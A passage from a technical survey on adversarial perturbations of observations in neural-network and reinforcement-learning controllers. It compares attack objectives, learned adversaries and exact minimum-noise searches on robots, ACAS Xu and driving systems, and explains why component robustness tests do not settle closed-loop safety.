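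This objective leaves out the plant. In the one-number system, the squared change in the command is $k^2\delta_t^2$, which is the same for $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$. The objective therefore determines the size of the perturbation but not its sign. But in the three-step example, only alternating signs produced a violation.

A small change in the command does give some reassurance, because Zhang and colleagues proved an upper limit on the harm. The limit uses the total variation distance $D$, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If no admissible perturbation shifts the policy's distribution of commands by more than $D$, the loss in expected reward from any starting state is at most

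$$2\left(1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)R_{\max}\,D,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the limit is about $19{,}800\,R_{\max}D$. Total discounted rewards can't differ by more than $200\,R_{\max}$ in any case, so the theorem gives information only when $D$ is below about 1%. It explains why training for smooth responses might help, but for most controllers it is far too loose to certify anything.

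### Choosing when to perturb

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, objected that perturbing every frame is wasteful and easy to detect. In Pong, a wrong move costs nothing while the ball is far away and loses the point when the ball is close. They added a switch $b_t$, equal to 1 if the attacker acts at step $t$ and 0 otherwise:

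$$\min_{b,\,\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{L} r_t \quad\text{where the controller sees } x_t+b_t\delta_t \text{ and } \sum_t b_t\le\Gamma .$$

With $L$ steps there are $2^L$ ways to set the switches, and each choice changes the later observations, so the problem can't be solved directly for a long game. Lin and colleagues used a heuristic instead. They attacked only when the gap between the policy's highest and lowest action probabilities exceeded a threshold, reasoning that a trained policy has strong preferences when the choice matters. The heuristic adds almost no computation, and in five games it lowered the score as much as attacking every frame while perturbing about a quarter as many frames.

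But the gap measures how strongly the policy prefers an action, and in a poorly trained policy it can be large even when the choice of action matters little. The rule also has no direct counterpart for a continuous steering angle. In the one-number system with a gain of 0.6, if only the state at step 20 matters, perturbing the last four steps achieves 94% of the largest possible deviation. The controller responds to an observation error in the same way at every step, so the tester cannot identify those four steps from the controller alone. The tester also needs to know how quickly the effect of an error decays in the closed loop.

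The same paper also describes an attack that steers the policy to a chosen state. The attack predicts future video frames, plans a sequence of actions that leads to the target, and perturbs each frame so that the policy takes the planned action. It reached the target more than 70% of the time. Planning over several steps takes the plant's behavior into account, but it requires a model that predicts that behavior.

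### Lowering the estimated future value

Making the best action less likely doesn't necessarily make the worst one more likely. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, made this criticism of the earlier work and aimed for the worst action instead. Many training algorithms produce a critic, a second network $Q(x,u)$ that estimates the total future reward after command $u$ in state $x$. The objective, in the form that Zhang and colleagues later corrected, is

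$$\min_{\|\delta_t\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ Q\big(x_t,\ \pi(x_t+\delta_t)\big).$$

The true state $x_t$ stays in the first position because the command acts on the true plant. The original version put the perturbed state in both positions, so it partly measured how bad the perturbed state would be if it were real. Pattanaik and colleagues also tried a simpler attack that draws several random perturbations and keeps the one with the lowest estimated value. Their tests included low-dimensional tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, whereas earlier attacks had all used images.

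This objective accounts for consequences only as well as the critic predicts them. The critic is needed only during training, so an outside tester may not have it. Some algorithms, including the widely used PPO, train a critic that estimates the value of a state but not of a command. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a new critic from runs of the finished controller, penalising large changes in its output when the command changed slightly. This requires extra simulations before the attack begins, but each attack step then takes little computation. Even an accurate critic usually predicts what will happen if observations are correct from the next step on, whereas the attacker intends to keep perturbing them.

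### Minimising the robustness value over the run

A falsification tool can treat the whole sequence of perturbations as its input and solve

$$\min_{\delta_0,\dots,\delta_{T-1}}\ \rho(\varphi, x, 0) \quad\text{with } \|\delta_t\|_\infty\le\varepsilon \text{ for every } t,$$

where $x$ is the trajectory that the perturbed loop produces. Of the four objectives, only this one refers to the safety requirement. It needs a written formula and a simulator, and a run of 300 steps with 17 observed quantities has 5,100 numbers to choose. Derivatives of the loop give all the slopes in one backward pass, and without them the search is very large. The result is a fixed sequence for one starting state, which may fail from another. The robustness value also says nothing about how likely the sequence is.

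Reward is a poor measure of whether a controller meets its requirement. Fan and colleagues tested controllers trained to earn reward while keeping safety violations rare. In a driving simulator, their attack raised the average number of steps above the speed limit from 0.01 to 11.93 per run, while the average reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. For a simulated drone that had to stay within a corridor and below a speed limit, reward and violations both rose as the bound on the perturbation increased, so a test that measured only reward would have recorded an improvement. Violations went from about 9 to 256 in runs of 300 steps, and reward from 829 to 964.

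Counting violations can also be misleading. On another drone task, larger perturbations ended most runs early, which lowered the total number of violations even though the rate per step kept rising. Evaluating a requirement over the run avoids this problem if the requirement also covers the event that ended the run.

### The adversary's own control problem

The attacker's choice at one step affects the next state, and so affects what later perturbations can achieve. With a fixed controller, the attacker faces a control problem of its own. Leave out the external input and define

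$$g(x,\delta)=f\big(x,\ \pi(x+\delta)\big).$$

The controller is now part of the plant, and $\delta$ is the command. For an attacker who wants to minimise the controller's total reward, the lowest achievable value $V$ satisfies

$$V(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big[r\big(x,\pi(x+\delta)\big)+\gamma\,V\big(g(x,\delta)\big)\Big].$$

This is the Bellman equation of an ordinary decision process in which the attacker's reward is the negative of the controller's. The best perturbation depends only on the current state unless the controller has memory, in which case the attacker's state must include that memory too.

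The same idea works for a safety margin. When $h(x)\ge0$ must hold throughout a run of $T$ steps, set $V_T(x)=h(x)$ and work backwards:

$$V_t(x)=\min\Big(h(x),\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}V_{t+1}\big(g(x,\delta)\big)\Big).$$

$V_0(x_0)$ is the lowest robustness value that any admissible perturbation can produce. In the three-step example it is −0.08, the violation that the alternating signs produced. A requirement with nested time windows needs extra state variables, such as the time since the last gear change. The computation is difficult because it needs $V_t$ at every state. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables give 10,000 states and six give a trillion.

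Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*) therefore used reinforcement learning to train a second neural network to choose the perturbations. This requires many runs with the controller but none of its derivatives. They compared several attacks on four simulated walking and running robots trained with PPO. The table gives the average reward over 50 runs, where a lower reward means a stronger attack.

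| Robot and bound | No perturbation | Random noise | Critic | Largest command change | Retrained critic | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

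The attack using the original critic did less harm than random noise on two of the four robots, so following a gradient isn't enough to make an attack strong. The learned adversary did the most harm on all four. On Ant and HalfCheetah, the earlier attacks mostly made the robot stop, while the learned adversary made it move backwards.

A controller can be vulnerable to perturbed observations even without a neural network. Zhang and colleagues computed an exactly optimal policy, stored as a lookup table, for an agent that has to reach a target and avoid traps in a small grid world. An adversary that could shift the agent's observed position by one cell repeatedly sent it into a trap. A controller that used eight internal states to remember past observations almost eliminated the effect. Memory helps because false positions that may each look plausible are inconsistent as a sequence.

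### Results from 2025 and 2026

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, compared controllers trained with PPO and with SAC, a newer algorithm that learns from fewer simulated steps. They also trained hardened controllers. The 2021 approach to hardening alternates between training the controller and training the adversary, which roughly doubles the number of simulated steps. Nakanishi and colleagues proved that, for a fixed controller, the adversary's value function is the controller's worst-case value function with the sign reversed, so one critic can serve both and the adversary needs no runs of its own.

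The table shows average rewards over twenty runs. "Lowest" is the worst average under any attack tested, and "hardened" is whichever of the paper's two methods had the higher "lowest" value.

| Robot and controller | No perturbation | Uniform noise | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 3,018 | 3,122 | 871 |
| Hopper, SAC | 3,199 | 3,213 | 2,979 |
| Hopper, hardened SAC | 3,297 | 3,297 | 3,212 |
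| HalfCheetah, PPO | 5,917 | 5,674 | −128 |
| HalfCheetah, SAC | 10,985 | 6,411 | −51 |
| HalfCheetah, hardened SAC | 6,027 | 5,900 | 4,647 |
| Ant, PPO | 5,628 | 5,586 | −404 |
| Ant, SAC | 6,583 | 996 | −1,953 |
| Ant, hardened SAC | 6,719 | 6,552 | 2,757 |

Ordinary SAC on Hopper lost only 7% of its reward under the worst attack, so an unhardened neural controller isn't always fragile. On Ant, however, plain uniform noise removed 85% of SAC's reward. Hardening the HalfCheetah controller reduced its normal performance by nearly half. The method needed 1 million simulated steps on HalfCheetah, while the strongest controller from alternating training needed 10 million and had a worst average of 3,504. On Ant, an older hardened PPO controller had a better worst average, 3,196, but needed 10 million steps instead of 3 million.

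A learned adversary can also fall short of the optimum. On the hardened HalfCheetah controller, an attack that used the critic reduced the reward to 4,647, while the four learned adversaries reduced it only to between 5,216 and 5,707. An optimal adversary would have done at least as much damage as the critic attack. The "lowest" column therefore shows the lowest reward that any attack reached, and the true minimum may be lower.

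Attacks that maximise the change in the command normally use the controller's derivatives, and critic attacks also need its critic. Fan and colleagues study an attacker who has only 20 recorded safe runs and access to a similar environment. From these, the attacker learns a score for unusual states, a model of the plant and a substitute controller, then perturbs the observation to raise the score of the predicted next state. The objective depends on the predicted state one step ahead, so the attack lies between the per-step attacks and a search over the whole run. In simulation, it caused more violations than random noise in 12 of 15 combinations of task and bound.

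This attack made a small wheeled robot leave an indoor track in 17 of 19 runs. An attack that maximised the change in the substitute controller's command succeeded in 4 of 10. An attack that used the real controller's critic succeeded in 3 of 10, because the critic was nearly flat within the bound and following its gradient mostly reduced the throttle. With the real controller's derivatives, the new objective and the largest-change objective both succeeded in 5 of 5, so the choice of objective seems to matter most when the attacker has only an imperfect copy of the controller.

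### The smallest noise that causes a collision

All these attacks fix $\varepsilon$ and search for harmful perturbations within that bound. An engineer choosing a sensor would rather know how large the errors can get before a violation becomes possible. For controllers with a short list of possible commands, an exact search can find this threshold from a given starting state.

The search relies on the fact that noise can affect the plant only by changing the command. Let $c(x,a)$ be the smallest perturbation of state $x$ that makes the network choose command $a$. It is zero for the command that the network would choose anyway. The quantity wanted is

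$$\Delta^*=\min_{\substack{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}\\ \text{leading to a violation}}}\ \max_t\ c(x_t,a_t).$$

The search builds a tree in which each node is a state and each branch is a command. A neural network verifier computes $c$ for every branch by bisection, repeatedly checking whether any noise below a given size can produce that command. The search first follows all branches that need no noise, then repeatedly extends the one that needs the least. Only the largest perturbation on a path counts, so a path that needs 0.4% noise at each of three steps beats one that needs 0.2% and then 0.9%.

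When the search first reaches a violation, it has already explored every path that needs less noise, so no smaller perturbation sequence can cause a violation from that state within the chosen number of steps. If the search stops early, it still gives a valid lower bound on the noise required. The guarantee applies to the simulated plant, up to the bisection tolerance, but unlike an invariant-set certificate, it doesn't cover longer runs.

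The main test case is a neural network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The network receives the distance to an intruder and two angles, and outputs one of five advisories, such as a turn or "clear of conflict". Coming within 500 feet of the intruder counts as a collision. There are far fewer collision states than possible starting states, so the search starts from a collision and works backwards to find earlier states and commands that could have led there. It ends at a state from which the aircraft would have received "clear of conflict" twice in a row.

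The smallest errors found to cause a collision were 0.63% of each quantity's range, or about 385 feet in distance and 2.3 degrees in each angle. Errors in the bearing to the intruder did the most harm. With the other two inputs accurate, a bearing error of about 5 degrees was enough to cause a collision. Most of the collision trajectories required errors in more than three quarters of their steps, and all required errors in more than one, so a test that perturbs a single observation would have missed them.

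The guarantee holds for each collision state separately. 0.63% is the lowest noise level found among the sampled collision states, and a state between them could need less noise. An outer search by Bayesian optimisation came close to this minimum after about 110 tree searches, while random sampling needed more than 200. But the Bayesian search converged to 0.65%, because its statistical model assumes a smooth function and the required noise changes abruptly near the true minimum.

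The number of possible command sequences limits the method. Over 15 steps, a cart that can be pushed left or right has about 33,000 sequences, and a system with five commands has about 30 billion. The search skips sequences that need large perturbations, but it has to explore more sequences to find a violation when the controller is robust. Continuous commands must first be reduced to a finite list. In a test with two aircraft flying in formation, perturbations found this way were applied to the original continuous controller. The aircraft came closer together, but no run ended in a collision.

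The exact answer also provides a benchmark for the attacks described earlier. In 50 trials with a cart that balances a pole, the smallest noise that could topple the pole or drive the cart out of bounds was 1.6% of each input's range.

| Method | Noise at first success | Noise at which every trial succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Learned adversary | 1.65% | 2.5% |
| Planned choice of critical steps | 13.2% | 18.5% |
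| Timing by the controller's preference | 14.7% | 23.9% |

An engineer who trusted the timing attack would have overestimated the tolerable sensor error about ninefold. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two lower methods, which are designed to perturb few steps rather than to use little noise. On this small system, though, the learned adversary came very close to the true minimum, which supports treating the attack as a control problem.

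### Random noise of the same size

Random noise usually does less harm than an adversary because random errors mostly cancel, while an adversary can make every error push the state in the same direction. In the one-number system with a gain of 0.6, perturbations of at most $\varepsilon$ can push the state to $1.2\,\varepsilon$. If each perturbation is instead an independent random number between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the state has a standard deviation of $0.4\,\varepsilon$, a third of the worst case. The gap widens as errors take longer to decay. With a gain of 0.15, they decay slowly, and the worst case is $3\,\varepsilon$ while the standard deviation is about $0.28\,\varepsilon$, nearly eleven times smaller.

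Random runs estimate how often a violation happens, but only for the noise distribution sampled. On Fan and colleagues' robot, random noise at the same bound caused no exits in five runs, but even a true exit rate of 45% would produce that result one time in twenty. At twice the bound, random noise caused no exits in nine runs, while an attack that used the controller's derivatives caused exits in all nine of its runs. Adversarial runs show that a harmful sequence exists within the bound, but not how often it would occur.

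Training a controller with perturbed observations may protect it against random noise more than against an attack. Fan and colleagues tested three controllers trained this way, one of them with uniform noise. On a task where a car drives in a circle, random noise caused between 0.1 and 15 violations per run with these controllers, compared with 48 with the ordinary one. The attack caused 65 to 72, compared with 97 with the ordinary one. On a drone task, the attack caused more violations with all three than with the ordinary controller.

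Some worst-case sequences are plausible, however. With a gain of 0.15, the most harmful perturbation in the one-number system is a constant error of size $\varepsilon$, which an uncalibrated sensor could produce without any attacker. With a gain of 1.6, the most harmful sequence switches sign at every step, which a sensor is much less likely to do by accident. A tester who finds a harmful sequence can compare its pattern over time with recorded sensor errors, since the size of the perturbation alone isn't enough to judge whether a sensor would produce it.

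## Why component sensitivity does not decide system safety

Testing a neural network on its own takes far less work than testing the control loop around it, and many researchers test only the network. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed work from 2017 to 2021 on attacking and defending the AI in self-driving vehicles. About three quarters of that work tested only a component, such as an object detector, without the rest of the driving software or the car's motion. Such tests measure component sensitivity, which is how much one component's output changes when its input changes slightly. They do not measure whether that change leads to a system-level violation, such as a collision.

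The step from "this network is easily fooled" to "this system is unsafe" needs four premises:

1. The error occurs in a state that the system visits.
2. It lasts long enough, at a moment that matters.
3. Later processing stages and feedback do not absorb it.
4. The changed trajectory crosses the boundary set by the specification.

A single error has to meet all four conditions. A detector that sometimes fails for a long time and sometimes fails close to an obstacle may never do both at once.

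### How a fooled network can leave a system safe

A network may be wrong only on inputs that never occur when the system runs. Suppose that, in the one-number system, a perception network measures deviations below $5\varepsilon$ to within $\varepsilon$ and returns nonsense for larger ones. A component test with inputs spread evenly from $-10\varepsilon$ to $10\varepsilon$ fails on half of them. But at a gain of 1.0, each step keeps a tenth of the old deviation and adds at most $\varepsilon$, so a run that starts at zero stays within $1.2\varepsilon$ and never reaches the deviations where the network fails. Likewise, a component test may fail on a pixel pattern that will not appear in front of the camera because no roadside sticker or laser can produce it.

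The effect of a perception error also depends on when it occurs. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a perception component is safe, points out that failing to detect a vehicle can be hazardous when the vehicle is close and harmless when it is far away. Similarly, the stop-sign car is no less safe if it misses the sign at 40 metres but detects it at 35. The paper's argument therefore concerns patterns of errors over a whole drive rather than single frames.

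The next stage may filter out even an error that occurs close to an obstacle. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) studied a typical tracker used with a camera that takes 30 frames a second. The tracker keeps an object for 60 frames after the last matching detection, so an attack meant to erase a stop sign has to fool the detector 60 times in a row. If each frame succeeds independently with a probability of 98%, the chance of doing so is about 30%. At 90% per frame, it is below 0.2%. Feedback also reduces the effect of errors. In the one-number system with a gain of 0.6, that effect halves at every step.

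Later stages can also make an error worse, as Jia and colleagues showed with the same tracker. Their attack removes the box that the detector draws around a car and adds a similar box slightly to one side. From this shift, the tracker calculates a false sideways velocity for the car. When the detector recovers a few frames later, the car's true position is too far from the predicted one to match. The tracker then keeps the false track for up to two seconds, and it needs six frames of detections before it starts a new track for the real car. On 20 clips of recorded driving, attacking three consecutive frames almost always worked, whereas attacks that only erased the box succeeded at most 25% of the time. Recorded video doesn't change when a car brakes, so the experiment measured false tracks, not crashes.

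Finally, the trajectory may change without breaking any requirement. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) reports that position errors typically lead to a safety violation when they are at least half a lane width, about one metre, because the car then assigns other vehicles to the wrong lane. An attack that shifts a detected vehicle by 20 centimetres succeeds against the detector, but the planner will usually still keep a safe distance.

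### Four gains compared

The one-number system shows how little the controller's sensitivity says about the outcome. The sensitivity is simply $k$. Each observation error moves the next state by at most $k\varepsilon$, and the loop then multiplies that deviation by $|1.1-k|$ at every step. If the signs of the errors are such that all their effects add up, the deviation approaches

$$k\varepsilon\big(1+|1.1-k|+|1.1-k|^2+\dots\big)=\frac{k\varepsilon}{1-|1.1-k|},$$

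provided that the loop is stable. Suppose that the specification requires the state to stay within $2.5\varepsilon$ of zero.

| Gain $k$ (sensitivity) | Factor per step | Worst lasting deviation | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | grows without limit | violated |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | $2\varepsilon$ | met |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | $1.11\varepsilon$ | met |
| 1.6 | −0.5 | $3.2\varepsilon$ | violated |

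The least sensitive controller and the most sensitive one are both unsafe. At $k=0.05$, an attacker can hardly change the command, but the correction is also so weak that a constant error of $\varepsilon$ takes the state past the limit in 26 steps. At $k=1.6$, the correction overshoots, and the alternating errors from the three-step example take the state past the limit.

The requirement holds for every gain from one sixth to 1.5. The worst deviation is $2.5\varepsilon$ at both ends of that range, although the controller at the upper end is nine times as sensitive as the one at the lower end. The worst deviation is smallest at a gain of 1.1, where it is $1.1\varepsilon$. Ranking these controllers by sensitivity alone would put the unstable one first.

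Neural controllers can overshoot in the same way. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, perturbed the measured angle of a pole that a neural network balances on a simulated cart. In a million steps with random errors, the largest deviation was about 0.07 degrees. Errors of the same size, with signs chosen to match the loop's natural oscillation, produced a deviation of about 0.44 degrees. Testing the network alone cannot reveal that oscillation, because it comes from the cart and the controller together.

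### How a robust network can belong to an unsafe system

A controller that always outputs zero is perfectly robust, because no perturbation can change its command. But in the one-number system, it lets every deviation grow by a tenth at each step.

Training for robustness can make a network less sensitive to changes that should affect its output. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) examines handwritten-digit classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes. These classifiers had also become insensitive to changes that make a person see a different digit. An attack that used this weakness reduced their accuracy to that of random guessing, even for classifiers with a mathematical guarantee of robustness. The equivalent fault in a car would be a braking command that stays the same as the obstacle gets closer.

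A controller can also respond to its inputs and still be consistently wrong. For ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, many researchers have verified properties of a single pass through the network, for instance that it commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop under favourable conditions: perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight. They worked backwards from collisions to the starting states that lead to them, and usually found such a state in less than a minute. In one case the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into that path. Because the analysis assumed perfect sensors, robustness to observation errors would not have prevented these collisions.

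Speed explains why ACAS Xu collisions required sensor errors in the noise search described earlier but not in Bak and Tran's work. The network in the noise search did not take speed as an input, while Bak and Tran varied the speeds of both aircraft, and many of their collisions involve a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. Speed also explains why some proofs succeed. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved the safety of two simpler systems of this type, one of them with both speeds fixed. When Bak and Tran restricted their own aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved that a version of the loop with rounded inputs was safe with the same networks as in the collisions.

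A test that perturbs only observations misses disturbances that act directly on the plant. If an outside push of at most $\omega$ acts on the one-number system at every step, the worst lasting deviation is $\omega/(1-|1.1-k|)$. This is $1.11\omega$ at a gain of 1.0, $2\omega$ at 1.6 and $10\omega$ at 0.2. The controller with a gain of 0.2 keeps the effect of observation errors within the limit, but a gust or a slope affects it nine times as much as the controller with a gain of 1.0.

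Delay changes the order again. If the controller receives each observation one step late, the loop becomes

$$x_{t+1}=1.1\,x_t-k\,x_{t-1},$$

which settles only for gains between 0.1 and 1. At 1.0 the state oscillates forever, and at 1.1, the best gain without delay, the oscillation grows by about 5% per step. The controller's sensitivity is the same as before.

The delay could arise even if every team meets its own requirement. Suppose one team has to deliver position estimates with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and does so by spending an extra step on each image. Another team has to deliver a controller that is stable with accurate observations, and picks a gain of 1.1. When this controller uses the delayed estimates, the car weaves.

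A mismatch of this kind probably contributed to one of the ACAS Xu collisions. The software expresses the direction to the intruder as an angle between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, so the value jumps from one end of the range to the other when an intruder crosses directly behind the aircraft. The conversion is correct, but a few seconds before the collision the jump coincided with a switch from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) search for such mismatches between perception and planning in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*. They hide one vehicle from a planner, find the shortest gap that still causes a collision, and then restore as much of the correct scene as they can. With the remaining errors, perception still scores very well on standard measures, but the planner breaks a driving rule.

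**Rare and accumulating errors.** A component test covers a chosen set of inputs and often averages the results, but the closed loop can drive the system to the inputs where the component fails. In *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, Dean and Recht (2020) construct an example with an unstable one-variable plant. Perception is exact in the tested range except at one point, and it reports zero at that point and everywhere outside the range. A sequence of target positions inside the range leads the state to the bad point, where the controller receives zero and omits a correction. The state then reaches the edge of the range, beyond which the controller makes no corrections, and grows without limit.

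The average error of this perception system over the tested range is zero. A guarantee for the loop therefore needs a bound on the error at every point, which takes much more data than a bound on the average. In the method that Dean and Recht analyse, halving the guaranteed gap to the best possible control takes about 32 times as much data if the camera measures one quantity, and 128 times as much if it measures three.

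Small errors can add up over a run. In imitation learning, a network learns to copy an expert's commands from recorded runs, and a natural component test compares its commands with the expert's on similar runs. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some problems, the network's error in operation exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. This can happen even when the plant is stable both on its own and under the expert's control, and it affects every smooth imitator that always gives the same command in the same state.

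The proof uses two plants, each with its own expert, and the recorded runs do not show which plant they came from. Each expert stabilises its own plant but would destabilise the other. A network that closely copies the recorded commands must therefore destabilise one of the plants. A network that did nothing would be safe in both but would fail the copying test. The theorem concerns the worst case, and Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid it. Copying works if the expert's runs cover the surrounding states widely enough, and in their simulations, networks that committed to several commands at a time accumulated less error.

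### When sensitivity does bound the system

Component sensitivity becomes useful once it is combined with a fact about the loop. Suppose that, with accurate observations, any two runs get closer together by a factor $c<1$ at every step. Control engineers call such a loop contracting. Suppose also that an observation error of $\varepsilon$ changes the command by at most $L\varepsilon$, and that a change in the command moves the next state by at most $b$ times as much. A perturbed run and an unperturbed run from the same start then satisfy

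$$|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}|\le c\,|x_t-x'_t|+bL\varepsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad |x_t-x'_t|\le\frac{bL\varepsilon}{1-c}\ \text{ at all times.}$$

The controller's Lipschitz constant, $L$, limits how steeply its output can change. A component test is meant to measure this sensitivity, but it gives no information about $c$. In the one-number system, $L=k$, $b=1$ and $c=|1.1-k|$, and these values give the formula used for the table.

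*Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) shows that a loop with a linear plant and a ReLU-type network contracts if the slope of the whole loop, plant and network together, is below 1 everywhere. For nonlinear plants in continuous time, *Learning Certified Control using Contraction Metric* (2020) derives a bound of the same form. The distance between the two runs eventually stays below the size of the disturbance divided by the rate of contraction, times a factor for how unevenly the chosen distance measure weights different directions.

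The small-gain condition requires less information. It treats the plant and controller as two blocks and assigns each a gain, the largest ratio between the size of its output and the size of its input. If the product of the two gains is below 1, a disturbance shrinks each time it goes round the loop, and all signals stay bounded. The controller's Lipschitz constant limits its gain, which is one reason *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) looks for tight estimates of it.

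Gains measure only size, not direction, so the small-gain condition can reject loops that are stable. For example, a stable plant that shrinks each deviation to 0.9 of its value at every step has a gain of 10, because under a constant push the state settles at ten times the push. With the proportional controller from before, the condition therefore accepts only $k<0.1$, although the loop is stable for every positive $k$ below 1.9. The condition is this strict because it also has to cover a controller of the same strength that pushes in the wrong direction, which would stop the loop from settling once $k$ reaches 0.1.

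An unstable plant has no finite gain, so the condition can't be applied to it directly. Wang, Weng and Daniel first stabilise the plant by moving a linear approximation of the neural controller into it, then apply the condition to the rest of the controller. The result depends on the approximation. For the one-number system, a linear part of 1.1 makes the condition hold for every stable gain, from 0.1 to 2.1, but with a linear part of 0.6 it holds only from 0.1 to 1.1.

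Several experiments show how loose these bounds are for real networks:

- On the cart and pole, the condition based on the Lipschitz constant certified measurement errors of up to 0.014 degrees. A method that computes the range of the network's outputs directly, and uses it to find a set of states that the loop can't leave, certified errors about five times as large.
- In *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022), networks imitate a conventional controller. The Lipschitz constant of the difference was generally orders of magnitude above what an earlier stability condition allows, yet an exact optimisation method proved stability even for small networks on which that condition failed.
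- Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, bounded how strongly a thrust disturbance can affect a docking spacecraft. The full analysis gave 1.15, and small-gain methods gave between 1.79 and 2.10.

The loose methods remain useful because they scale to deep networks. In another test by Wang, Seiler and colleagues, the full analysis gave no result for networks of 80 layers or more, while some small-gain methods worked with 5,000 layers. Their new method, which keeps part of the information about how the plant and network interact, also worked with 5,000 layers. For the spacecraft, it gave 1.23 to 1.48.

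Perception can go through a similar argument. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, start from a circular problem. Perception is reliable only near its training data, and the system stays near the training data only if perception is reliable. In the one-number system, suppose that the perception error is at most $\varepsilon$ at zero and grows by at most 0.4 for each unit of deviation. The worst deviation is $G$ times the largest error, where $G$ is 2 at a gain of 0.2, 1.11 at 1.0 and 3.2 at 1.6, as in the table. The largest error $e$ therefore satisfies

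$$e\le\varepsilon+0.4\,G\,e,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-0.4\,G}\quad\text{if } 0.4\,G<1.$$

The same perception component is good enough for one controller and not for the others. With a gain of 1.0, the state stays within $2\varepsilon$, but with a gain of 0.2, it can reach $10\varepsilon$. With a gain of 1.6, the product is 1.28, so the argument gives no bound, and the loop can become unstable.

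### What component tests can establish

Component tests are still worth running. Engineers can test every new version of a network on the same recorded dataset with little effort and no risk to anyone, before the vehicle or a simulator has been built. A collision in a closed-loop run does not identify which component failed, but engineers can find out by feeding the recorded inputs through each one.

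Component tests are least reliable for ranking whole systems. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) found in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that two networks with identical prediction error can drive very differently. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) partly explain why in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*. Recorded driving contains few dangerous moments, so they hardly affect the average error. The usual error measure also gives the same score to a drift into the left lane and a drift into the right lane, even if only one lane is occupied.

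Component data can support stronger conclusions about system safety when combined with some assumptions about the vehicle. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) starts from the number of measurements perception can make while the car crosses the distance in which it has to start braking. The stop-sign car covers the 25 metres between 40 and 15 metres from the sign in just under two seconds, so a camera running at ten frames a second records about 18 frames. If the detector misses the sign in half of all frames and the misses are independent, it misses the sign in all 18 about four times in a million. If the misses have a common cause, such as fog or a dirty lens, that probability could be as high as one in two. The miss rate per frame is the same in both cases, so the tester also has to measure how errors depend on one another.

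A few conclusions don't require a model of the plant. If a verifier proves that no admissible perturbation changes the command in any state the system visits, the perturbed loop behaves exactly like the unperturbed one, so it is exactly as safe. The proof can't cover all possible states when the controller chooses from a short list of commands, because the command has to switch somewhere in the state space.

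Component tests can also rule out a design. If a perception network gives the same output for an empty road and for a road with a pedestrian on it, a planner that relies only on that output must treat both roads the same way. It will either brake on the empty road or fail to brake for the pedestrian, however well the rest of the car works.

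## Measured gaps between component failures and system failures

Few experiments measure a component's failures and the resulting system failures in the same set-up. Wang and colleagues did so with the stop-sign car from the first section. They took published attacks that use a pattern on the sign to hide it from an object detector, drove a simulated car towards each altered sign and counted how often the car crossed the stop line.

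### Altered stop signs

The experiment covered five attacks on four detectors. Wang and colleagues printed the altered signs at full size and filmed them from the driving lane of a real road, at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They divided these distances into nine ranges and measured how often each detector missed the sign in each range, using at least 400 video frames per range. In the simulator, they then randomly discarded correct detections at the miss rate measured for the car's current distance, and left the tracker, planner and controller unchanged.

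The detectors missed the altered signs in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames, averaged over the nine ranges. The car drove towards each sign ten times at each of three speeds (25, 30 and 35 miles per hour). Wang and colleagues report that it never crossed the line in these 150 runs.

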